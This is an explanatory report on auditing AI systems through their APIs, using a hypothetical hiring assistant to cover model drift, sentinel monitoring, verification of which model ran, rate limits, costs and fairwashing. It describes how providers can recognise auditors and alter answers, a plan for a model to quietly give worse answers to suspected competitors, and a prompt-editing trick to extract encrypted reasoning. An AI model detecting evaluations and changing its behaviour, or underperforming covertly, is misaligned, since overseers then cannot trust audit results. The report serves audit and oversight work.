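A dated name identifies only the model, so the provider may still change the filters, hardware or serving software around it. The provider may also retire the model. Anthropic returns an error when a customer requests a retired model, so the auditor knows that the system she tested is gone, whereas Together AI's redirect returned an answer.

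The auditor should test a dated version where one exists and say so in her report. She can't do this with the hiring assistant, because its address has no version number. The recruitment firm can change the assistant's system prompt or the model behind it at any time. If the firm rents the model under an alias, the model's provider can also change it without the firm doing anything.

### What a detected change leaves open

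Detecting a change in a system's outputs does not reveal its cause. Logprob tracking responds to new weights, a new system prompt, different chips and updated software, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish between them. In 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X on three occasions, and from the outside each change could have looked like a new model. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

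If the auditor knows which model the recruitment firm rents, she can narrow down the source of a change by monitoring the assistant and, on the developer's own API, the model itself. A shift in both on the same day points to the developer, while a shift in the assistant alone points to the firm or its host.

A detected change may not affect the behavior an auditor tested. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on coding tasks, and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference.

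A finding can also change without a monitor detecting it. If someone adds "prefer recent qualifications" to the system prompt, the gap in verdicts between older and younger applicants might double while the verdicts on recent graduates' CVs stay the same. A monitor that tested only those CVs would report no change. To learn whether a finding still holds, the auditor has to repeat some of the test that produced it.

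### Monitoring with sentinel prompts

The auditor of the hiring assistant gets neither logprobs nor control of the temperature, but she can still use the idea behind B3IT. CVs on the borderline between two verdicts respond most to a small change. She can send a fixed set of them, called sentinels, throughout the audit:

1. Before the audit, she sends a few hundred CVs three times each and keeps 40 that got mixed verdicts. She then sends each of the 40 ten times as a baseline. She doesn't reuse the replies that she selected the CVs by, because the selection makes those verdicts look more evenly split than they are.
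2. On another day, she sends each sentinel ten more times. If this batch already differs from the baseline by more than chance, the endpoint varies from day to day and she needs a wider limit.
3. On every day of the audit, she sends another batch, mixed at random among the audit's own queries.
4. She sends a batch when the audit ends and another just before she publishes.

For each batch, she calculates how far each sentinel's interview rate has moved from the baseline and averages the 40 absolute differences. If each sentinel has a 50% chance of an interview and nothing has changed, this average is about 18 points, because ten replies per sentinel leave a lot of sampling noise. It exceeds 23 points only about 1% of the time, so she uses 23 as the threshold. An update that moved each CV's logit by 1, some up and some down, would raise the average to about 26 points, and she would detect it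 almost nine times in ten. For sentinels that aren't evenly split, she can find the threshold by shuffling the "baseline" and "new batch" labels among the replies. At $0.10 per query, a batch costs $40.

Sentinels are poor at detecting partial changes. If 16% of requests reached the altered system, as in Anthropic's worst hour, the average would rise by less than half a point. The auditor is more likely to notice such a fault if she reads a sample of the explanations and checks any metadata for changes in the model name.

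A single batch above the limit isn't enough to declare a change. With a 1% false-alarm rate and seven batches after the baseline, there is a 7% chance of at least one false alarm. She should send a fresh batch the next day and treat the endpoint as changed only if that one also exceeds the limit. If it does, she should split her data at the last batch that looked normal and report a separate rate for each period.

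Next she checks whether the audited behavior has changed. Suppose the audit found a 13-point age gap in interview recommendations. If the verdicts differ within a third of the pairs, resending 200 pairs measures the new gap to within about 8 points, which is enough to show that a gap remains but not that its size is unchanged. With 800 pairs, the margin falls to about 4 points. If the new gap is clearly different, or if she can't afford enough pairs to tell, the old finding applies only to the dates before the change.

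She should repeat this test when the sentinels confirm a change, when the provider announces one that could affect the assistant, and when anyone wants to rely on a result after a long period without monitoring. At the logprob study's average of 0.86 large changes a year, an endpoint has a 19% chance of a large change within three months and a 58% chance within a year. These figures assume that changes arrive at random and that the assistant is typical of the endpoints in that study, but they are still a reason to distrust a year-old audit that nobody has rechecked.

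### Proof of which model ran

All these methods infer the model from its behavior. A provider that cooperates could offer something closer to proof.

The cheapest option uses the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Many systems draw a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. With the same model, prompt and seed, someone who repeats the calculation should get nearly the same tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% matched. For those that don't match, their method calculates

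gap = (logit + T × noise) of the verifier's token − (logit + T × noise) of the provider's token

where T is the temperature. If the verifier's token wins by 2.31 to 2.30, rounding is a good explanation for the mismatch. If it wins by 2.31 to 0.40, the provider probably ran something else. Averaged over 300 tokens, the gaps separated a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and some were hard to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

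Sampling at temperature 0 adds no noise, so an auditor can already use this method on open-weight models without the provider's seed. At any other temperature, the provider has to share the seed and its sampling settings. In both cases the verifier needs the weights, so only the developer or someone the developer trusts can check a closed model.

Providers could also record a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations as it runs. With these fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, since a provider could generate an answer another way and then run the model over it. This would save the provider little money, because it would still have to run the full model.

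A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that particular weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. In principle this suits closed models, but it is far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes 803 seconds to prove each token from a 13B Llama model, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token reply.

Trusted hardware is more practical. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed report of the code and weights inside it, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. When Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8B model and 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

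| Method | What the provider has to supply | Does the verifier need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed | Seed and sampling settings | Yes |
| Activation fingerprints | A few bytes per token, recorded as the model runs | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof with each reply | No |
| Trusted hardware | Suitable chips, signed reports and a published hash of the weights | No |

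A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. If the auditor recorded the hash during her audit and the endpoint reported the same one in March, she would know that the weights were the same, even for a closed model. To know which model the weights belong to, she would also need the model's developer to publish the hash. The report covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If the recruitment firm adds its system prompt outside that area, it could insert "prefer recent qualifications" the day after the audit without changing the hash.

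## What do rate limits, prices and terms of use do to an audit?

Larger samples, repeats and daily sentinels need more queries, and the provider sets their price and how fast an auditor can send them. The provider can also withdraw features that a test depends on, or close the auditor's account.

### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, two reference pages for customers, give these limits for the lowest standard tier of account:

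| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per minute | 2,000,000 in, 400,000 out | 1,000,000 |
| Spending per month | $500 | Set for each customer |

New Anthropic accounts may start with lower rate limits. OpenAI raises a customer's limits automatically as she buys more credit. Anthropic does not, according to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but a customer can request higher limits once she uses half of her current ones. An auditor with one short project may never use that much.

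Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 CVs five times each, for a total of 15,000 requests. At 60 requests a minute, this takes 250 minutes. Anthropic warns that it may enforce such a limit as one request per second, so she may not be able to send 60 at once and then wait.

The request limits in the table would let the auditor finish in about four minutes, but the token limits are tighter. If each request has 1,500 input tokens and gets 500 in reply, including any reasoning, the audit takes at least 19 minutes on Opus 5.5. For output, Anthropic counts only the tokens that the model writes. OpenAI counts each request as its estimated length or the maximum reply length that the customer allows, whichever is larger. If the auditor allows 50,000 tokens so that no reply stops partway, GPT-6 Astra's limit covers only 20 requests a minute, and the audit takes 12.5 hours.

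Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that OpenAI had raised GPT-5's entry limit from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000. That change cut the time needed for the same 30 million tokens from almost 17 hours to one hour.

### What the audit costs

The price of the audit is

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

At the standard prices that OpenAI and Anthropic list, the 15,000 requests cost:

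| Model | Price per million tokens (in / out) | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $240 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $480 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $600 |

OpenAI charges half price for requests that customers submit in a batch and whose results they collect later. But customers on the lowest tier can have only 3 million input tokens of GPT-6 Astra requests waiting at a time, so she would have to split the audit into at least eight batches. The hiring assistant is more expensive than any of these models because she pays the recruitment firm's price of $0.10 per query, which comes to $1,500 for the audit.

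Agents cost far more, because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step. In a run of 100 steps where each step adds 2,500 tokens, 500 of them written by the model, the last step has 250,000 input tokens and the whole run has 12.6 million. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, that run costs about $129, or $18 if the provider caches the repeated text and charges its lower rate for rereading it.

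Even with caching, 15,000 such runs would cost $270,000. The $600 that paid for the CV audit covers 33 runs. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 CVs with no failures. Published failure rates for agents are often based on few runs, and price is probably one reason.

Caching can also speed up an audit, because Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache toward its input rate limit. This run would count as roughly 250,000 input tokens instead of 12.6 million.

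Continuous monitoring has a running cost, which can end a project even when each day is cheap. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They compare the yearly cost of three other methods at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Monitor | What it checks | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DailyBench, had it continued | Five models, four times a day | $1,825 |
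| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | One endpoint, every hour | $332 |
| Model equality testing | One endpoint, every hour | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | One endpoint, every hour | $0.14 |

The auditor also needs money in reserve to repeat part of her audit if a monitor detects a change.

### When collection takes too long

The longer an audit takes, the more likely the system is to change partway through, so that the audit measures two systems. If the recruitment firm's plan allows 200 CVs a day, 15,000 requests take 75 days. At the logprob study's average of 0.86 large changes a year, the chance of at least one during those 75 days is 16%, compared with 0.04% if the audit takes 250 minutes.

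The chance is much higher for some names. OpenAI lets customers query "chat-latest", which refers to the model currently used in ChatGPT. It announced new versions of "chat-latest" on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. An audit from mid-May to the end of June would have mixed results from three versions.

A spending cap can split an audit in the same way. Suppose the auditor tests Fable 5.2 in December on an account with a $500 cap and spends $100 on a pilot. The remaining $400 pays for 12,500 of her 15,000 requests, and then the API rejects the rest until January 1 unless Anthropic raises the cap. If she tests the occupations in alphabetical order, all her results for teachers and welders come from January, and a change in the system could look like bias against welders. She can avoid this by shuffling the CVs before she starts.

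Access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the auditor's account. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and announced on July 1 that it had restored access. An auditor who started in the first days after launch could have lost access partway through the audit.

### Requests that get no answer

Some requests fail even when the auditor stays within her rate limits. OpenAI rejects requests if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, and returns a different error when a model is overloaded. Failed requests count toward those limits, so a program that immediately resends each one gets even fewer answers.

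Requests that fail because of a rate limit may differ from those that succeed. CVs that list long careers contain more tokens, so when the auditor is close to her token limit, the API may reject an older applicant's CV but accept a younger applicant's. If she leaves out the failed requests, she loses some of the older applicants she meant to study.

She can work out how much the missing replies could matter without assuming anything about them:

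lowest possible rate = (1 − m) × r

highest possible rate = (1 − m) × r + m

Here r is the failure rate among the replies, and m is the share of requests that got no reply. Suppose 750 of the 15,000 requests return nothing (m = 5%), and 143 of the 14,250 replies fail the auditor's test (r = 1.0%). The failure rate over all requests is then between 0.95%, if none of the missing replies would have failed, and 5.95%, if all of them would have. Sending ten times as many requests would not narrow this range of five percentage points if 5% still got no reply.

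The range doubles when she compares two groups. If the assistant recommends 53% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones in the replies she received, and 5% of the requests for each group failed, the gap over all requests could be anything from 7.9 points in favor of younger applicants to 2.2 points in favor of older ones. These extremes are unlikely if the failures came from a busy server, but she can't rule them out from the replies she has.

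A survey by Chauvin and colleagues shows the same problem in real data. They sent a one-letter query to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 103 gave no correct response, many because of rate limits, especially on free models. Of the other 710, 164 returned logprobs, which is the 23% reported in the previous section. The share of all 813 endpoints could be from 20% to 33%, depending on how many of the 103 can return logprobs.

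The best remedy is to resend the unanswered requests later, in random order. If 700 of the 750 now get a reply, the range shrinks from 5 points to 0.3. She should resend only requests that failed for technical reasons, because a refusal is a result. OpenAI's software libraries retry some errors automatically, so her log should record every attempt.

### Features that disappear

An auditor can't buy a feature that the provider has withdrawn. Logprob tracking, the cheapest monitor in the table above, normally uses one-token replies. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. Sixteen-token replies would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, so the change was only a minor obstacle.

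The loss of logprobs is more serious, and it affects other models besides GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove logprobs and temperature settings from any request with reasoning on, and GPT-6.1 Sol, like Astra, can't run with reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra can, but it reasons by default, so an auditor who turned reasoning off to control the temperature might be testing a mode that few customers use. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also reasons, and its provider let Lau and colleagues run it only at a temperature of 0.6.

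Their test for training data also needs prefilling, in which the customer writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. An auditor could prefill "Recommendation:" and get the verdict as the next word. Some providers have withdrawn prefilling for newer models, and Claude Fable 5 returns an error if a request uses it. OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, so auditors without existing access can't use it to bring out abilities that prompts miss.

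A more recent restriction affects tests with long conversations. To find out whether an early remark about age changes a later answer, an auditor would edit that remark and keep everything else the same. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API now returns an error if she edits an earlier message and sends back the model's reasoning from a later one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says she can drop the reasoning instead, but the model then answers without it, so the two versions differ in both the remark and the reasoning. She could drop the reasoning from both versions, but that would test a conversation that ordinary users don't have.

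Replication also becomes harder. The API accepts Fable 5.2's reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one. If a second auditor replays the saved conversation from an unlinked account, the API removes the reasoning and answers without returning an error, so she may not realize that she is running a different test.

### Why companies impose limits

OpenAI says it sets rate limits to stop attackers from flooding the API, share capacity fairly and keep the service stable. Anthropic introduced the restriction on editing conversations to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A user could change the text before an encrypted block of reasoning to get Claude to decrypt and print the block. Anthropic says that distillers do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train can gain dangerous abilities without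 Claude's safeguards. It applied the rule to new accounts first because most of the abuse came from them. It acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

These reasons are credible. The attack by Carlini and colleagues, which recovered part of a model through its API, used the same logprobs that auditors want. But OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 doesn't explain why the temperature setting was removed. Restrictions that stop attackers also usually stop auditors. To a provider, an audit can look a lot like distillation, since both may involve a new account that sends thousands of systematically varied queries.

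### Terms of use and safe harbors

Anthropic's terms prohibit distillation and restrict reverse engineering. Anthropic blocks some requests under these terms and labels them "reasoning_extraction", so an auditor who asks a model to write out its full reasoning may get a refusal. Since September 24, 2026, she may have to pay for the refused request even if the model wrote nothing. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use prohibited customers from circumventing rate limits or bypassing safety measures. An auditor who spread her queries over five accounts to get around a rate limit, or tested whether a filter could be fooled, could break these terms while doing useful work.

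Data retention rules can also restrict an audit. Anthropic normally keeps data from the use of Fable 5.2 for 30 days, so an auditor who promised real applicants that nobody would store their CVs couldn't use the model without special permission.

The usual penalty is losing the account. In October 2026, Anthropic began letting companies that resell access identify the customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer alone. If the recruitment firm doesn't use this system, the auditor's tests could put the firm's whole account at risk, which gives the firm a reason to close her account first.

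*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue them. The second is a technical safe harbor, in which the company also promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies, and researchers could appeal. The second promise matters more to most API auditors, because a company can close an account in minutes without going to court. At the time, OpenAI and Cohere had policies that partly covered such research, though their scope was unclear.

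A safe harbor wouldn't raise a rate limit or restore access to logprobs. A promise from the model's developer also wouldn't bind the recruitment firm, which has its own terms, so the auditor would need the firm's written permission. To get it, she would have to tell the firm about the audit.

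## What if the company recognises the audit and changes its answers?

Once the recruitment firm knows which account belongs to the auditor, it can send that account different verdicts from the ones its customers get. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to look unbiased. The firm intends to change the audit's result, which distinguishes this from a model detecting a test by itself or a host serving a cheaper model to save money.

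The firm may recognize the auditor even if she doesn't identify herself. A new customer who sends thousands of CVs in pairs that differ only in the graduation year is easy to spot. When asked, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit usually identified such requests as fairness or bias tests, so the firm could use a model to screen every new account.

### Why altered answers look honest

Suppose the auditor sends 200 CVs with a 2015 graduation date and 200 with a 1985 date, and will pass the assistant if the gap in interview recommendations is at most 5 percentage points. The assistant recommends 122 of the younger applicants (61%) and 96 of the older ones (48%), a gap of 13 points. Before replying, the company changes the answers for 16 of the older applicants to "interview". The auditor then counts 112 older applicants recommended (56%), a gap of 5 points, and passes the assistant.

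A fairer assistant that really recommended those 112 older applicants would have returned the same 400 verdicts. Any calculation on the verdicts gives the same result for both assistants, so the auditor can't tell them apart.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that if any set of answers to the auditor's queries could meet the threshold, a company that knows the queries can find such a set and return it. If no set could, every company would fail and the test would be useless. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the company can alter those answers too.

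The proof assumes that the company recognises the queries, knows what the auditor is measuring, and can return any answer it likes. It also assumes that the auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. Real audits may not meet all these conditions. An API auditor usually sends queries one at a time, so the company can't plan all its changes in advance. It could still track the gap as the queries arrive and change a verdict whenever the gap got too large. But if it wrongly guessed that the auditor was testing for gender bias, it would change the wrong verdicts.

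If the company can recognise the audit and change its answers, a pass applies only to the answers the auditor received, which may differ from those users get. The auditor should therefore state whether the company knew which account was hers. A failed audit is harder to dismiss as the result of changed answers, since a company has little reason to make itself look more biased than it is.

### How many answers the company has to change

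Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the smallest number of changes that could work:

changes ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, each changed verdict moves a group's rate by half a point, so the firm can hide an excess of 0.01, or one point, by changing two verdicts. Fewer changes are needed when one group is small. If the auditor sent 360 younger CVs and 40 older ones, each change to an older applicant's verdict would move that group's rate by 2.5 points, and the firm could hide the excess of 8 points with four changes instead of 16.

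With 200 CVs in each group, however, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 10 points, so a firm one point over the limit would pass or fail largely by luck, even if it was honest.

The auditor can try to catch changes by including check queries, for which she already knows the honest answers from another source. If the company changes m of n answers and she includes k check queries, then

chance of catching a change = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

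Here q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a check query as one. For 400 queries and q = 1:

| Changed answers | 5 check queries | 20 check queries | 50 check queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 16 | 18% | 56% | 87% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | 99% |

If the company recognizes one check query in five, q is 0.8, and the 88% falls to 81%.

The formula treats one mismatch as proof of manipulation, but the hiring assistant's answers vary even without manipulation. In an earlier example, it gave different verdicts on two submissions of the same CV 24% of the time, so the auditor would expect about five mismatches among 20 check queries from an honest firm. She could use only CVs whose verdicts never varied in repeated tries, but a careful firm would change the borderline verdicts, where a change looks like ordinary variation. For a system this variable, comparing rates between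 accounts is more informative than checking for single mismatches.

### Testing from ordinary accounts

A company can't tailor its answers to an auditor it doesn't recognise. To test covertly, she needs accounts that the company can't link to her and queries that look like normal use. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest changing IP addresses and imitating ordinary users. For the hiring assistant, she might spread her CVs over several weeks, vary them more, and mix in applications for other jobs. She could also ask employers who already use the assistant to submit her CVs with the ones they receive.

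All of this costs more and takes longer, which gives the system more time to change. Using several accounts may also break the company's terms of use. Some auditors can't work covertly at all. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify companies before an audit.

### Comparing two sources

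An auditor who has to identify herself to the company can still compare the answers she gets with a second source, such as the website that users see or an employer's records of past verdicts. This works only if the company hasn't tailored the second source to her as well.

Answers from the audit interface and the website rarely match perfectly, even when the company is honest. The audit interface might have a field for gender, for example, while the website accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names and will sometimes be wrong. She therefore needs to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest company. If she expects 6 in 100 comparisons and finds 20, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

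Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues tested this approach in a simulation. They trained a simple model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicted an income above that level for women at 24% of the rate for men. A simulated company then changed 32% of the women's negative predictions to positive on its audit interface, which was enough to pass the four-fifths test. The auditor guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. When she used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons, she had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

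The auditor can't rely on the company to tell her how many mismatches to expect. If she accepted the recruitment firm's claim that its two interfaces normally disagree on 30% of CVs, she would dismiss mismatches caused by manipulation as normal. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that a company that can influence the expected mismatch rate can always hide its changes. They recommend estimating the rate from outside data, such as a census.

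### Knowing what plausible answers look like

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly how a competent system would answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* studies an auditor who has a set of examples with correct answers. She suspects manipulation if the company's answers contain more errors than a good model would make, because changing answers to remove a gap between groups often makes some of them wrong.

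The auditor must keep her examples private, because a company that knows them and knows how many errors she will accept can choose answers that pass both of her tests. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. In that case, removing the gap from a biased system's answers tends to make them more accurate, so the altered answers look more competent.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues simulated audits with celebrity photographs and US census data on employment. The simulated companies removed gaps of 10 to 20 points by applying standard methods for repairing bias only to the answers they gave the auditor. The researchers then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples and measured the largest gap a company could hide without exceeding the error limit. This gap fell to zero in only one of the four cases shown, in which the model had to tell whether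 a person was smiling. Good models make few errors on this easy task, so altered answers stand out.

The method would suit an audit like Gender Shades, but not one of the hiring assistant, because invented applicants have no correct verdicts.

Knowing what type of model the company uses could also limit manipulation. If the assistant simply added up points for each qualification, a few verdicts would determine many others, so the company couldn't change one without changing others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the model can fit any set of answers, this advantage disappears and no way of choosing queries is better than random sampling. This is true even if the company must keep its answers to the audited queries when it changes the model after the audit. Large language models are very flexible, so knowing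 that the assistant runs on one would probably help little.

### Hiding the real audit in a larger one

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a protocol for a regulator who can dictate how an audit runs. She and the company first agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 CVs. The company records its verdicts on all of them and sends her a cryptographic digest, which doesn't reveal the verdicts but lets her detect later changes to them. She then picks 400 CVs at random and looks up their verdicts by private information retrieval, which lets her read entries in the company's database without the company learning which ones.

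In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list of 2,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the position she wants. The company multiplies each verdict by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The zeros remove every other verdict, so the total is the verdict she asked for, and only she can decrypt it. A lookup took about one millisecond in a database with room for roughly a million yes-or-no answers. The auditor learns only the 400 verdicts she looks up, which limits how much she could find out about the company's model.

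The company no longer knows which 400 CVs count, so it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000. Hiding an excess of 8 points takes at least 80 changes among 2,000 verdicts, compared with 16 among 400. Both are 4% of the total, so a check query is no more likely to reveal a change. The protocol helps because the auditor's sample is random. If the company reduces the gap in the candidate set to exactly 5 points, it will still fail about half the time, because her 400 CVs will show a larger gap. To pass reliably, it has to change more verdicts than the minimum, and the extra changes make it easier to catch.

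Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets. In each case, the company wanted to hide half of its gap, and the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set. With 50 check queries, the results included:

| Data and groups compared | Changes if the company knows the audit set | Changes if the audit set is hidden | Chance of detection, known set | Chance of detection, hidden set |
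|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech in tweets, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection chances are calculated from the formulas and were not tested on a company that was changing answers. In all seven of the paper's comparisons, the number of changes for the hidden set matches a company that removes its whole gap instead of half of it. Removing the whole gap doubles the share of altered answers, so the chance of detection also roughly doubles. Detection remained very unlikely for the tweets because the gap was only 0.8 points and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data.

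Under the protocol, the company knows the whole candidate set and could answer all of it with a fairer system than the one its users get. An auditor could detect this only through check queries whose answers are independently known. The protocol also requires the company's cooperation, so an ordinary API customer can't use it.

### Meta's Ad Library

A company can also mislead an auditor by fixing only the examples she is likely to check. Reuters described such a case in December 2025, using internal documents from Meta. The article is in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of prize-winning work, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

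In 2024, Japanese regulators were looking for scam ads by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists." By the end, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none in the last four days.

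Japan didn't impose the verification rules. Meta added the tactic to a global playbook for dealing with regulators and used it in markets including the United States, Europe and India. Carrier Management (2025), which republished the article, quotes a document that describes the keyword lists for each country as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for."

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads was not misleading. He said the company had removed them from its platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater."

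Deleting the ads did protect users from them, whereas changing answers only for the auditor leaves users unprotected. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge all of Meta's advertising, and Meta had cleaned up the results of the searches it expected them to make, so those results could improve much more than the platforms did. Searching for new terms, or checking a random sample of all ads, would have been a better test. From outside, the cleaner results looked the same as a general fall in scam ads, and only internal documents showed how Meta had produced them.

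On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta is breaking EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads, as Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission*. Meta can respond before the final decision.

The recruitment firm could use a similar tactic if the auditor published her CVs. It might correct the verdicts on those CVs for every customer and leave the rest of the assistant unchanged. She should therefore draw new CVs for any follow-up audit.

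### Tailored answers or a different product?

Two accounts may get different answers even if the company isn't tailoring them to auditors. A company's app and its API can differ in how they choose between models. The company may also switch off safety classifiers for auditors in a research program, who could then see more harmful answers than the public does. These differences apply to everyone who uses a given product or program, whereas tailoring depends on whether the company thinks a customer is an auditor.

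A discrepancy between researchers' data and what users see doesn't by itself show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues report that researchers found differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* mentions inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to scientists, and a study of Facebook during which the recommendation algorithm behaved differently than before. In all three cases, the researchers' data was a poor guide to what users saw.

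The auditor of the hiring assistant can test for tailoring with three accounts on the same plan, one that the firm knows is hers and two that look ordinary. She sends the same CVs from all three, with the same settings and in random order, so that a system update affects them equally. If the two ordinary accounts agree and the known account gets better results for older applicants, something about that account is affecting the results. If two replies to the same CV disagree 24% of the time by chance, she needs about 750 CVs, each sent once from every account, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two accounts.

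Even a clear difference between the accounts might be accidental. Companies often release a new version to some customers first, and the auditor's known account could have received it early. If the difference appeared again in a later test with new accounts, this would be less likely. The auditor would still need the company's records or an explanation from its staff to learn why it treated the accounts differently.

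### Have AI providers done this?

The real cases these papers cite involve social media companies, and the dishonest provider in the papers' experiments is simulated. The papers therefore show how a company could deceive an auditor, but not how often language model providers do so.

Anthropic originally planned for Claude Fable 5 to give worse answers to suspected competitors without telling them. Anthropic disclosed the plan, and the targets weren't auditors, so this isn't evidence that the company tried to pass an audit dishonestly. But a provider could use the same technique to identify auditors and change the answers they receive. The safeguard might also have affected some auditors by accident, because someone testing how well Fable 5 does AI research could have looked like a competitor and received answers that understated the model's ability.

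A company that tailored its answers carefully would leave few traces for outsiders to find, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that the practice is rare.

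## What does deeper access add, and when do auditors get it?

If the recruitment firm gives the auditor's known account better results than her other accounts, she needs the firm's records to find out why. To check other claims, she needs access to logprobs, fine-tuning, the model's weights or its training data, and each of these leaves some uncertainty of its own.

### From logprobs to company records

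Logprobs can reveal effects too small to see in verdicts. Suppose that changing the graduation year lowers one CV's chance of an interview from 66.5% to 64.5%. An auditor counting verdicts would have to send each version about 8,900 times to have an 80% chance of detecting this. With logprobs, a few replies are enough if each reply starts with the verdict. She still wouldn't know whether the effect holds for other CVs, or whether the firm's software changes some verdicts after the model has written them.

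Logprobs can also guide a search for faults, because they may show that an edit brought a CV closer to rejection even if the verdict didn't change. Casper and colleagues list attacks guided by these probabilities among the techniques that need more than black-box access.

Fine-tuning can show that a model has an ability it normally refuses to use. The auditor trains the model on a few examples in which it complies, then repeats the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company used fine-tuning to estimate what a malicious user could get out of gpt-oss, its open-weight release. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organizations other than the major AI labs have the necessary infrastructure. The assessors' comments changed the final procedure.

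A model that has the ability may still fail such a test because the auditor chose poor training settings, which Casper and colleagues say can take weeks or months to get right. A model may also pass because the training taught it the ability instead of revealing it, so the training examples should contain none of the knowledge that the test measures.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower a chosen output. The auditor can also study activations to find out what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than a set of harmless replies.

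This approach works less well for the hiring assistant. The graduation year is in the model's input, so its activations almost certainly contain it. To learn whether the year affects the verdict, the auditor would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the verdict changes. Her classifier may also be too simple to detect something that the activations do contain. Even full access to the weights wouldn't help her find some planted backdoors, as an earlier section explained.

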